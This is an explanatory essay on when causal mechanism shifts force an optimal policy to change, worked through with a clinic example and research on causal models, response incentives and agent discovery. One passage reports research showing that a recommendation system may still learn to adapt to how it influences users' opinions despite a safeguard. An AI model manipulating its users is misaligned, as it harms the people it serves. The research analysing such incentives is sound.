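# When Causal Mechanisms Shift: Whether Optimal Policies Must Change, and What Role Causal Models Play in Robust Decisions

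## The question, and the concepts needed to state it

A policy is a rule that maps what a decision-maker observes to an action. A doctor who treats everyone with a certain symptom follows a policy, and so does a central bank that raises interest rates whenever inflation passes some level. How well a policy works depends on causes and effects outside it, such as how common the disease is, how reliably it produces the symptom, and how borrowers respond to higher interest rates. When some of these change, the policy that was best before may or may not still be best. Researchers in decision theory, causal inference, control theory, economics and machine learning all study this problem, largely using different terms.

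Two questions are easily confused: whether the best policy must change when a causal mechanism changes, and what a decision-maker must know to change the policy correctly. A causal mechanism is the rule that fixes how one variable depends on its direct causes. The first question concerns the environment and what the decision-maker values, and anyone with a full description of the old and new environments could answer it by calculation. Answering one question does not answer the other. For example, a shop may have to change its prices when its customers change, yet find the best new prices by trial and error, without knowing why the customers behave differently. A doctor's best policy may stay the same during an epidemic, but it takes some knowledge to see that. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, keep the questions separate. They assume that some change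 in the environment changes the best policy, then ask what an agent must have learned to adapt.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of a graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and a mechanism for each variable. The textbook section *Probabilistic Causal Models* uses an example that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, and both of these affect whether the grass is wet. The mechanism for "wet" is the probability of wet grass given each combination of rain and sprinkler. The mechanism for "sprinkler" is the probability that it is on, given the season.

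If the graph has no loops, the mechanisms multiply together to give the probability of any complete state of affairs:

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the direct causes, or parents, of the variable $V_i$. A graph together with a distribution that factorises along it in this way is a Bayesian network, but that alone does not make it causal. For example, *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) points out that the chain $V_1 \to V_2 \to V_3$ implies the same statistical independence as the reversed chain $V_1 \leftarrow V_2 \leftarrow V_3$. A distribution that fits one chain therefore fits the other as well.

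What makes a Bayesian network causal is that it also gives the right answers about interventions, which are outside changes to one or more mechanisms. The simplest kind is the hard intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(X = x)$, which fixes the value of a variable (or of several) whatever its causes are doing. In a causal Bayesian network the *truncated factorisation* gives the result of every hard intervention:

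$$P(v \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) = \prod_{i:\, V_i \notin X} P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) \quad \text{if } v \text{ agrees with } x, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The recipe is to delete the mechanisms of the variables that the intervention sets, put in the new values wherever those variables occur as causes, and leave every other factor alone. Before anyone touches the sprinkler, the joint probability is

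$$P(\text{season})\,P(\text{rain} \mid \text{season})\,P(\text{sprinkler} \mid \text{season})\,P(\text{wet} \mid \text{rain}, \text{sprinkler})$$

Turning the sprinkler on by hand removes the third factor and sets the sprinkler to "on" in the fourth. The first factor doesn't change, so the probability of a dry season stays the same. But *seeing* the sprinkler on is evidence of a dry season, and therefore of less rain.

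Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl, in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, describe the truncated product as a global condition and examine a more local alternative, modularity, under which a variable's mechanism stays the same when someone intervenes on other variables. Much of what follows depends on modularity, because if replacing one mechanism disturbed all the others, a model of the old environment would be of little use in the new one.

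Fixing a variable's value is a crude change, and Correa and Bareinboim (2020) argue in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* that many real settings call for interventions that respond to circumstances or involve chance. A *soft intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with a different conditional probability, and it may give the variable new parents as long as no loop results. Fitting the sprinkler with a rain sensor is a soft intervention because the sprinkler used to depend on the season and now depends on the rain.

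A soft intervention can presuppose knowledge of the graph. Nobody can make $Y$ depend on $X$ if $Y$ is already a cause of $X$, because the arrows would then form a loop. Richens and Everitt want to reason about agents without assuming that anyone knows the graph, and for this purpose they single out *local interventions*, which transform the value of a variable without reference to any other variable. A local intervention applies a function $f$ to whatever value the old mechanism produces:

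$$P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i; \sigma) = \sum_{v_i' :\, f(v_i') = v_i} P(v_i' \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

The symbol $\sigma$ labels the intervention. If $f$ is constant, the intervention is hard. Other local interventions include adding a fixed amount to a reading and swapping "yes" and "no". A *mixture* of local interventions picks one of them at random with set probabilities. Adding noise to a measurement is an example.

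### Decisions, and the clinic

An influence diagram adds a decision and a utility to the graph. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call the arrows into the decision "information links" because they show what the decision-maker knows when choosing. They also warn that influence diagrams do not in general have a causal meaning, so one has to assume that the remaining arrows reflect causes. That assumption holds from here on.

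In these terms a policy $\pi$ gives a probability to each action for each possible set of observations. Its *expected utility*, $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$, is the average utility that results when the decision-maker follows it. The best, or optimal, policy $\pi^*$ has the highest expected utility available in that environment, and the *regret* of any other policy is the shortfall:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

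A decision is *unmediated* if it affects utility directly and changes nothing else in the environment that matters to utility. One example, from Everitt and colleagues, is a university predicting the grades of its applicants, which affects how accurate the university is but not how the students perform. In their second example, a recommendation system chooses posts for a user. This decision is mediated because the posts may change the user's opinions, which in turn affect what the user clicks on.

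The rest of the argument uses one small example. A clinic sees patients who may have a disease, $Y$, and may show a symptom, $X$. The disease causes the symptom, so the graph is $Y \to X$. Thirty percent of patients are ill, and the symptom appears in 80% of the ill and 20% of the well. The clinic observes the symptom but not the disease, and must decide whether to treat. Treating an ill patient is worth +1, treating a well patient −1, and not treating 0. The decision is unmediated, since the +1 already includes any benefit from the treatment. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this kind of task anticausal because it infers a cause from its effect, as a dermatologist does when inferring melanoma from the look of a lesion.

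If a patient is ill with probability $p$, treatment has an expected utility of $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$. This is above zero exactly when $p$ is above 0.5, so the clinic should treat whenever illness is more likely than not. Patients who are ill and show the symptom make up $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$ of the total. Patients who are well and show it make up $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$. Together that is 0.38, and by Bayes' rule

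$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{symptom}) = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

Without the symptom the probability of illness is $0.06/0.62$, or about 0.10. The best policy is therefore to treat when the symptom is present and not otherwise. Its expected utility is $0.24 - 0.14 = 0.10$ per patient. With one yes-or-no observation and two actions there are only four policies that do not involve chance:

| Policy | Ill and treated | Well and treated | Expected utility | Regret |
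|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat if the symptom is present | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treat everybody | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| Treat if the symptom is absent | 0.06 | 0.56 | −0.50 | 0.60 |

A clinic that could see the disease itself would earn 0.30 per patient. The best policy still has zero regret, because regret compares a policy only with others that use the same observations.

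This calculation needed only the share of patients in each of the four groups, not the direction of the arrow. Starting from the symptom gives the same four shares if 38% of patients have it, and 63% of those and 10% of the rest are ill. A clinic that believed the symptom caused the disease would treat the same patients and do equally well, so it doesn't need to know the causal direction as long as its environment doesn't change. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the general point with the correlation between storks and births across Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both, and no amount of passive observation of the two variables can distinguish these cases without further assumptions.

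### Shifts as interventions

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the probability distribution a policy was chosen for and the one in which it is used. A *mechanism shift* is narrower, in that one or more mechanisms are replaced while the others stay the same. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) relates the two in the usual way, by treating the new distribution as the result of interventions on some mechanisms of the old causal model, with the graph unchanged. An intervention here is any replacement of a mechanism, whether or not a person intervened, so a hospital buying a new scanner and a virus mutating both count.

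Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the advantage of this description with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The joint distribution of altitude and temperature may differ considerably between the two countries because their stations stand at different heights, but the probability of a temperature given an altitude should be nearly the same in both, since the same physics produces it. Someone who splits the Austrian joint distribution in the causal direction, into altitude and then temperature given altitude, has to replace only the first factor to apply it to Switzerland. The opposite split, into temperature and then altitude given temperature, fits the Austrian data just as well, but both of its factors may change.

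In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) study planning when the planner sees only part of the state. They prove that a suitable random reassignment of a variable's values can turn any conditional distribution of that variable into any other. Different reassignments may produce the same distribution. Suppose a fair coin starts landing heads three times in four. Something may be turning half of all tails into heads, or it may be turning every tail into heads and half of all heads into tails. Calling a shift an intervention therefore excludes very little. To be informative, a description of the shift must also specify which mechanisms have stayed the same. Ceriscioli and Mohan also distinguish known shifts from unknown ones. A planner who knows the shift can put the new mechanism into the model and solve an ordinary planning problem, while one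 who does not must estimate the shift along with the state of the world.

Some changes do not fit the description naturally, and selection bias is the main one. Castro and colleagues describe a collection of skin images with biopsy results. Doctors refer a patient for biopsy only if the lesion already looks suspicious, so the collection does not represent pigmented lesions in general. The difference comes from how the data were gathered, not from a change in any mechanism that produces lesions. Richens and Everitt accordingly list selection bias among the shifts that interventions do not generate.

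Richens and Everitt argue that mixtures of interventions can reach any distribution over a fixed set of variables, which must include the distribution in the biopsy records. But such an intervention would not describe how the records came about, and predictions based on it can fail. For example, if a hospital admits people who have either of two unrelated complaints, the complaints will be negatively correlated among its patients. A model that attributes this correlation to a new mechanism by which one complaint affects the other wrongly implies that curing the first brings on the second.

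Selection does more or less harm depending on what drives it. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) considers the prediction of tumour volume from scans. If researchers discard scans because the images are noisy, the mix of images changes but the relation from image to volume does not. If selection depends on the volume in some way that the image does not capture, the relation differs between the sample and the population. Castro and colleagues add that selection on the disease alone can look like an ordinary change in prevalence. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) represents some hidden selection in the causal graph with two-headed arrows, the usual sign for a hidden common cause. In its worked example, however, one can no longer intervene on the two variables that determined selection.

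A change in the set of variables is the other awkward case. If patients begin to arrive with a second disease that produces the same symptom but needs a different treatment, the clinic's model has no variable for that disease, and so no mechanism to replace. The clinic needs a larger model. Richens and Everitt also set aside changes in the utility function, which they call task shifts. If a clinic comes to care more about side effects, its aims have changed, but the causes of the disease and symptom are the same.

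There are three rival answers to the question of what a decision-maker needs to cope with a mechanism shift. The first is a causal model. The main support for this answer is Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. The second is a rule that never has to change, because it uses only observations whose relation to the reward is the same in every environment considered. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) reports the common view that robust predictors depend on such invariant parts of a causal model. The third is something less than a causal model, such as feedback on how the policy is doing, or a model that predicts the next state from the present state and the action. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) gives this answer some support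 by proving that low average regret on a suitable family of goals requires an approximate predictive model of this kind, but does not in general reveal how the variables within a single state cause one another.

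## When the best policy must change and when it need not

### The exact condition

Let $\Pi^*(M)$ be the set of optimal policies in an environment $M$, which can include ties. Suppose a decision-maker follows a policy $\pi$ from this set, and a mechanism shift then turns $M$ into $M'$. The policy must change exactly when $\pi \notin \Pi^*(M')$, that is, when some other policy does better in $M'$. A policy can perform worse after the shift and still be optimal. For example, a farmer may harvest half as much in a drought year despite having sown on the best possible date.

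Ties complicate this slightly. If two policies were equally good before the shift and only one of them is still optimal, a decision-maker who happened to follow that one can carry on. The shift forces everyone to change only if none of the old optimal policies survives:

$$\Pi^*(M) \cap \Pi^*(M') = \varnothing$$

Richens and Everitt call a decision task *domain dependent* if there are two distributions over the environment's variables such that no policy is optimal under both. Their theorem about causal models covers only these tasks. This restriction is unavoidable because an agent that never has to adapt need not know anything about its environment.

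With three or more environments, every pair can share an optimal policy even when no single policy is optimal in all of them. Suppose drugs A and B cure one strain of an infection, B and C cure a second strain, and A and C cure a third. Any two strains have a drug in common, but no drug cures all three.

### Prevalence in the clinic

In the clinic example, suppose that the share of patients who are ill changes from 30% to some other value $p$, while ill and well patients show the symptom as often as before. Only the mechanism of the disease has changed. Treating patients with the symptom now reaches $0.8p$ ill patients and $0.2(1-p)$ well ones, so per patient it earns

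$$0.8p - 0.2(1-p) = p - 0.2$$

Treating nobody earns 0 and treating everybody earns $2p - 1$. Treating only patients without the symptom earns $p - 0.8$, which is always less than the $p - 0.2$ the old rule earns. The old rule is therefore best when $p - 0.2$ is at least 0 and at least $2p - 1$, which holds for every $p$ from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Patients who are ill | Ill among those with the symptom | Old rule earns | Best policy | Best policy earns |
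|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 41% | −0.05 | Treat nobody | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | Old rule or treat nobody | 0 |
| 25% | 57% | 0.05 | Old rule | 0.05 |
| 30% | 63% | 0.10 | Old rule | 0.10 |
| 80% | 94% | 0.60 | Old rule or treat everybody | 0.60 |
| 90% | 97% | 0.70 | Treat everybody | 0.80 |

A fall in prevalence from 30% to 25% halves the benefit of the clinic's rule, but the clinic has no reason to change it. At 15%, most patients with the symptom are well, and the rule does more harm than good.

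A clinic might accept a small loss to avoid the trouble of changing. Let $\delta$ now stand for the largest regret that a decision-maker will tolerate, and $\Pi^\delta(M)$ for the set of policies whose regret in $M$ is at most $\delta$. No single policy serves two environments within this tolerance exactly when

$$\Pi^\delta(M) \cap \Pi^\delta(M') = \varnothing$$

Suppose the clinic wants one rule for two towns, one with a prevalence of 15% and the other with 90%. The old rule has a regret of 0.05 in the first town and 0.10 in the second, so the clinic can keep it if it tolerates a regret of 0.10. The best compromise is to treat everyone with the symptom and a random one in fifteen of the rest, which has a regret of about 0.093 in both towns. If the clinic tolerates only a smaller regret, it needs two rules.

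The table also illustrates how best policies change in general when there are finitely many actions and observations. Such problems have finitely many deterministic policies, and a randomized policy is an average of these, so it cannot beat the best of them. If a single mechanism changes, the expected utility of each policy is a linear function of that mechanism's probabilities. In the clinic, plotting the expected utility of the four policies against prevalence gives four straight lines, and the best policy is the one whose line is highest at the current prevalence. The best policy stays the same within a region and changes only at the border, where two lines cross. Its expected utility doesn't jump there because the two policies tie, so a clinic that is slow to notice that prevalence has fallen to 19% loses only 0.01 per patient. The positions of the borders depend on the mechanisms, and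 Richens and Everitt use this dependence to reconstruct a causal model from an agent's policies.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) gives an example with two mechanisms. A mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. Going right finds the cheese with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.70$, and going left with probability 0.30. Going right is best whenever $p$ and $q$ are both above 0.5 or both below it. Large changes can therefore cancel out, so if $p$ drops to 0.25 and $q$ to 0.1, going right still finds the cheese 70% of the time.

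Such regions disappear when the action is a continuous quantity. For example, a forecaster who wants to minimise the average squared error should predict the mean, so any change in the mean, however small, changes the best forecast. Keeping the old forecast after a small change adds little error, because if the mean moves by $d$, the average squared error is only $d^2$ higher than it would be with the new best forecast.

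### A safety margin

Sometimes a decision-maker knows roughly how large a shift is but not what it consists of. A simple bound then shows whether the old policy is safe. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each policy produces a probability distribution over outcomes, and the *total variation distance* between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

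$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, one can turn $P$ into $Q$ by moving at most $\varepsilon$ of probability between outcomes. Since no two outcomes differ by more than 1 in utility, expected utility changes by at most $\varepsilon$.

Now suppose that, among the policies that do not involve chance, $\pi$ leads its nearest rival by $\Delta$, and that the shift moves the outcome distribution of every policy by at most $\varepsilon$. The leader loses at most $\varepsilon$ and any rival $\pi'$ gains at most $\varepsilon$, so in the new environment

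$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}[U] \geq \Delta - 2\varepsilon$$

The old policy therefore stays optimal if $\varepsilon \leq \Delta/2$. If the shift is larger, the old policy's regret is at most $2\varepsilon - \Delta$.

This bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose bet A pays 1 with probability 0.55 and bet B pays 1 with probability 0.45, so that $\Delta = 0.1$. A shift that lowers A's probability by 0.05 and raises B's by 0.05 makes the bets equally good, and any larger shift of this kind makes B the better bet.

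The bound is very cautious for the clinic. The clinic's utilities run from −1 to 1, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 halves the old rule's lead from 0.10 to 0.05, which makes $\Delta/2$ equal to 0.025. Changing the prevalence moves the outcome distribution of "treat everybody" by the same amount and those of the other policies by no more. The bound therefore guarantees the old rule only for prevalences between 27.5% and 32.5%, whereas the exact range is 20% to 80%. The clinic can safely keep its policy across this wider range if it knows that only the prevalence has changed, because it then knows, for example, that treating nobody gains nothing. The bound doesn't use this knowledge, so it allows for a shift that hurts the old rule and helps its rivals as much as possible.

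### Shifts that leave the best policy alone

Suppose a decision is unmediated and the utility function stays the same. A policy then remains optimal under every distribution of the environment's variables if, for each possible observation, it chooses an action that is best in all the states compatible with that observation. An action's expected utility is an average over states, so an action that is best in each state is also best on average. If some observation has no such action, any response to it is suboptimal in at least one compatible state, and a shift that makes that state certain forces the policy to change.

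Two familiar cases pass this test, and Richens and Everitt prove that domain dependence rules out both. In the first, a single action is best in every state. If treatment did no harm to healthy patients, the clinic could treat everybody at any prevalence. The averaging argument holds only if the decision is unmediated, because otherwise an action that is best in every state might also make bad states more common. For example, an antibiotic may help each patient who takes it while routine use breeds resistance.

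In the other case, the decision-maker observes everything relevant to utility. A clinic that could see the disease would treat only the ill, whether they made up 3% or 60% of patients. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same conclusion for contextual bandits, which are repeated decisions in which someone observes some features, chooses an action and receives a reward. In the paper's setting, the environment can change how the features are distributed but not the mechanism that produces the reward from the features and the action. The paper shows that if there are no hidden features, ordinary optimisation over all the observed features finds the policy with the best worst-case reward across environments, without using causality or invariance.

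This result depends on two conditions that can fail in practice. Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that any combination of observed features can occur in every environment, because otherwise a policy learned in one environment would have to extrapolate in another. The decision-maker must also be free to choose any policy. If a clinic has to give all its patients the same dose, the best dose may change with the mix of ages, even though the clinic knows each patient's age.

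A shift can also change the spread of an outcome without changing its mean. In Richens and Everitt's example, utility is $D + Y$, where $D$ is the decision and $Y$ is a variable with mean 0 and variance $x$. Changing $x$ affects how variable the utility is but not its expected value. The example does not need the mean of $Y$ to be fixed, because $Y$ adds the same amount to utility whatever the decision, so changing its mean would not affect the best choice either.

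An investment shows the role of variance better. Suppose an investor with £100 can take a certain gain of £1 or a fund that gains £10 or nothing with equal chance. The fund then becomes riskier and gains £100 or loses £90 with equal chance. Its average gain is £5 before and after the change, so a *risk-neutral* investor, whose utility is the amount of money, always prefers the fund. An investor whose utility is the square root of her wealth is averse to risk. The certain gain gives her a utility of 10.05, while her expected utility from the fund falls from 10.24 to 8.65, so she should switch to the certain gain.

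Even a shift in the reward mechanism itself may be harmless. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, consider environments that change the reward but not the *effect* of a treatment, meaning the difference in expected reward between giving and withholding it for people with the same observed features. This happens exactly when the expected reward splits into two parts:

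$$\mathbb{E}^e[Y \mid x, t] = \psi(x, t) + \nu(x, e)$$

Here $Y$ is the reward (not the clinic's disease), $t$ the treatment, $x$ the observed features and $e$ the environment. The part that varies with the environment, $\nu$, is the same for every treatment, so it cannot change which treatment is best. In one simulated example, the environment shifts the reward up or down, but the effect of treatment is always $1 + x$, so the best policy in both environments is to treat whenever $x$ is above −1. On a sample from this example, tests rejected the hypothesis that the reward distribution was unchanged (p = 0.01) but not the hypothesis that the treatment effect was unchanged (p = 0.64).

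A policy can stay optimal even when the treatment effect changes. In a footnote, Saengkyongam and colleagues define *argmax-invariance*, which requires only that the same treatments are best for each $x$ in every environment, by whatever amount. The exact condition for a policy to stay optimal is slightly weaker, because it lets the sets of best treatments differ as long as they overlap. Saengkyongam and colleagues instead work with an unchanged effect because argmax-invariance does not support their theorems about generalising to new environments.

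### Hidden causes and changed rewards

When something relevant to utility is hidden, a shift can force the policy to change even if the reward mechanism stays fixed. The prevalence shift in the clinic is a mild example. *Invariant Policy Learning* gives a more severe one, with a hidden variable $U$ (here not the utility) and an observed feature $X^1 = \gamma U + \text{noise}$. Apart from a term that depends on another feature, the reward is $U$ for action 0 and $-U$ for action 1. When $\gamma = 1$, $U$ is more likely to be positive when $X^1$ is positive, so a decision-maker learns to choose action 0 when $X^1$ is positive and action 1 when it is negative. If $\gamma$ changes to −1, this policy gets the sign of $U$ wrong more often than not. If we leave out the other feature and take $U$ and the noise to be standard normal, the policy's average reward falls from about 0.56 per round to about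 −0.56. The distribution of $X^1$ is the same before and after, so monitoring that feature alone would not reveal the shift.

A hidden cause can affect which policy is best even if it is unrelated to anything the decision-maker observes. Richens and Everitt include such a variable in one of their diagrams and note that one might naively expect shifts in it not to affect the decision. Suppose treatment is dangerous for carriers of a certain gene, so that treating a carrier lowers the clinic's payoff by a further 1. The clinic cannot test for the gene, which is unrelated to the disease and the symptom. The old rule treats 38% of patients, so if a share $g$ of patients are carriers, its average payoff is $0.10 - 0.38g$. With 10% carriers, the payoff is 0.062. With 30%, it is −0.014, and the clinic should stop treating, even though nothing it observes about its patients has changed.

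A change in the reward mechanism can change the best policy even for a decision-maker who observes everything. Suppose that side effects subtract 1 from the reward whenever the clinic treats someone, and that curing an ill patient adds 2. If treatment always works, this gives the original values of +1 for an ill patient and −1 for a well one. If the disease becomes resistant and treatment cures only a share $r$ of ill patients, treating one is worth $2r - 1$. Once $r$ falls below 0.5, even a clinic that can see the disease should stop treating. A clinic that sees only the symptom should stop much earlier, when $r$ falls below about 0.79, because some of the patients it treats are well, which lowers its average gain from treatment.

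The earlier result about full observation requires a fixed relation from state and action to utility. Resistance changes that relation, so it does not contradict the result. Adding the strain of the disease to the model would make the relation fixed again. Resistance would then be a change in how common each strain is, and a clinic that could identify the strain would never need a new policy. So whether a policy must change depends partly on which inputs the policy uses.

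### Reacting to an observation and replacing a policy

Changing a policy means choosing a different action for the same observation. A doctor who treats one patient and sends the next one home because their symptoms differ is still following the same policy.

Kenton and colleagues make the distinction precise by asking when an intervention happens. A *pre-policy* intervention happens before the agent chooses its policy, and the agent knows about it and can adapt. A *post-policy* intervention happens afterwards, so the agent keeps its old policy even if that policy no longer makes sense. For example, a mouse can learn to go the other way if someone moves the cheese in every trial, but if someone moves it in one trial after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse goes where it always went.

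A policy that takes the changing condition as an input can react to a change instead of being replaced. If the health authority publishes the prevalence every week, the clinic can keep a single policy whatever the prevalence: treat nobody when it is below 20%, everybody when it is above 80%, and otherwise only those with the symptom. Richens and Everitt describe their idealised agent as a single policy of this kind, which takes both the observations and the intervention as inputs.

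Everitt and colleagues say that a policy *responds* to a variable $X$ if, under some circumstances, setting $X$ to a different value would change the decision while the policy stays the same. There is a *response incentive* on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to it. The decision-maker need not observe $X$. For example, the clinic's rule responds to the disease because, if an ill patient were made well, the symptom might disappear and the clinic would then not treat the patient.

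Their criterion for when a response incentive is possible uses only the graph. It relies on *d-separation*, a standard way of reading from a graph whether one variable can carry information about another. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, where a path can run along or against the arrows. Observing the middle variable of a chain ($A \to B \to C$) or a common cause ($A \leftarrow B \to C$) blocks the path. A common effect ($A \to B \leftarrow C$) blocks the path unless someone observes it or one of its own effects. For example, rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, so once we know that the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely.

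An observation is *nonrequisite* if it is d-separated from the utility given the decision and the other observations, so it cannot help. Everitt and colleagues delete the information links from all nonrequisite observations and show that a response incentive on $X$ is possible if and only if a directed path still leads from $X$ to the decision. Some optimal policy ignores all the nonrequisite observations, so if no path remains, changing $X$ cannot affect what this policy does. When a path does remain, they construct a model with the given graph in which every optimal policy has to respond to changes in $X$.

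In the university example, the grade-prediction system is given each applicant's high school and gender, but not their race. In the graph, race affects which school a student attends and the school affects later grades, but gender affects neither. The link from gender is therefore nonrequisite, while the path from race through the school remains. The system may thus have an incentive to respond to race even though race is not an input, but it has no incentive to respond to gender. Withholding the name of the school removes the incentive to respond to race.

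The criterion shows only that a response incentive is possible for some numbers. In the clinic example, the path from disease to symptom to decision exists at any prevalence. At 30% every optimal policy responds to the disease, but at 15% the best policy is to treat nobody, which doesn't depend on the disease. We can also learn little from response incentives about when a policy must be replaced. No path leads from the gene to the clinic's decision, so there can be no response incentive on the gene, yet a rise in the number of carriers forces a new policy.

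### Which mechanisms matter to a policy

*Mechanised graphs* show how the choice of policy depends on the mechanisms of other variables, which ordinary influence diagrams leave out. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) introduces them for games because a player's policy may depend on the parameters of the game and on the other players' policies. Each variable $V$ gets an extra node $\tilde V$ that represents its mechanism, and the mechanism of a decision is the policy. An arrow from $\tilde V$ to the policy node $\tilde D$ means that some change to the mechanism of $V$ would lead the decision-maker to choose a different policy. In the mouse example, arrows run to the policy from the mechanism for slipping and from the mechanism that places the cheese.

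These arrows are an exception to modularity because a policy is itself a mechanism, and an adaptive decision-maker replaces its policy when another mechanism changes. In an environment that contains other decision-makers, a single outside change may therefore alter several mechanisms at once.

Kenton and colleagues use the same idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat is not an agent either, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in cold weather. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues also count the reinforcement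 learning process that trains a policy by trial and error as an agent, but usually not the trained policy, because it is frozen and won't adapt.

Testing whether a system is an agent therefore requires a shift that changes its best policy. If a mouse keeps going right when $p$ falls from 0.75 to 0.6, we learn nothing about whether it can adapt, because going right is still best. Kenton and colleagues require experiments that change the optimal policy, and the system must have a chance to learn about them. They also assume that an agent breaks ties between policies in a fixed order, because an agent that switched between equally good policies for no reason would appear to be responding to a change.

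Under these assumptions, a theorem gives a graphical criterion for which mechanisms can matter. The criterion adds an imaginary extra cause $\hat V$ of the variable $V$ to the graph. There is an arrow from $\tilde V$ to the policy if and only if $\hat V$ is *not* d-separated from the utility given the decision and the observations. If it is d-separated, changing the mechanism of $V$ leaves the expected utility of every action the same for every observation, so the decision problem is unchanged. If it isn't, there are mechanisms for the other variables under which some change to $V$'s mechanism changes the best policy.

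The criterion agrees with the results for the clinic:

- An extra cause of the disease reaches the utility through the disease, which the clinic does not observe. Prevalence can therefore matter.
- An extra cause of the symptom reaches the utility through the disease too. The symptom is a common effect of the disease and the extra cause, and observing it opens the path. The reliability of the symptom can therefore matter.
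- An extra cause of the gene reaches the utility directly through the gene. The share of carriers can therefore matter, although the gene has no connection to the decision.
- If the clinic could see the disease, this would block the paths from the extra causes of both the disease and the symptom, and neither mechanism could matter.

As with response incentives, the graph shows only what can matter. Prevalence passes the test, but most changes in prevalence don't require the clinic to change its rule.

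Mechanisms can also affect a policy indirectly. To stop a recommendation system from manipulating its users' opinions, Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that this may not work if developers fit the model to past clicks. A change in how people react to recommended posts would then change the model, which would change the reward and so the policy. The system would adapt to how it influences people, even though the ordinary influence diagram shows no incentive to influence them. A model built in some other way might avoid the problem, but the ordinary diagram is the same in both cases.

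### When another player's policy matters

If an agent's environment contains other decision-makers, their policies are among its mechanisms, and a change in one of those policies can force the agent to change its own. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, call another decision *strategically relevant* to the agent's decision if the agent must consider the rule behind the other decision to find the best rule for its own. They gave the extra-cause criterion for this case, and Kenton and colleagues extended it from decisions to variables of any kind.

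Suppose a family doctor examines each patient and marks the referral letter "urgent" or "routine", and the clinic reads the mark before deciding whether to treat. The doctor's rule for using the mark is relevant to the clinic. If the doctor starts marking every letter "urgent", the mark no longer carries information, and a clinic that relied on it needs a new policy. In the graph, the mark is a common effect of the patient's condition and the imaginary extra cause, and reading it opens the path between them. The clinic's rule is also relevant to the doctor, because the value of marking a letter "urgent" depends on how the clinic responds. The doctor and the clinic must therefore each consider the other's policy to find their own best one.

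If the clinic acquires a perfect test for the disease, the doctor's rule stops being relevant to the clinic, because seeing the disease blocks the path. The doctor still has to consider the clinic's rule. One can therefore work out the clinic's best policy first, then the doctor's. Koller and Milch use strategic relevance this way to split large games into smaller ones solved in sequence, which they report can greatly reduce the computation needed to find an equilibrium.

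## The case that a causal model is necessary

### Identical records, opposite policies

Suppose two towns have clinics with identical records. In both, 38% of patients have the symptom, and 63% of those patients and 10% of the rest have the disease. In Town A the disease causes the symptom, as in the example so far. In Town B the symptom causes the disease, as when chronic inflammation leads to a more serious disease. Both clinics treat the patients who have the symptom, and both are right to do so.

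Then something in the water gives everyone the symptom, which is the intervention $\mathrm{do}(X = 1)$. In Town A this has no effect on the disease, so 30% of patients are ill, as before. In Town B it causes the disease at the usual rate, so 63% are ill. Treating everybody now earns $2 \times 0.30 - 1 = -0.40$ per patient in Town A and about 0.26 in Town B. The clinic in Town A should therefore treat nobody and the clinic in Town B everybody, although their records until then were the same.

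A decision-maker who can't tell the towns apart must act the same way in both. If it treats a random share $t$ of patients, its regret is $0.40t$ in Town A and about $0.26(1-t)$ in Town B. The best compromise is to treat about 40% of patients, for a regret of about 0.16 in each town. Anyone who achieves lower regret in both towns must be using some information about which variable causes which.

Richens and Everitt turn this kind of argument into a general theorem. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a new ward where the patients have all received some treatment. The treatment may have cured some diseases and caused side effects, and the doctor can't experiment on the patients to find out. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. In their conference slides, they describe a similar problem for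 an AI medical assistant. Because people tend to take painkillers when they feel ill, the assistant learns to treat painkillers as a sign of disease. It may then give bad advice to someone who takes them every day on prescription for recurring headaches.

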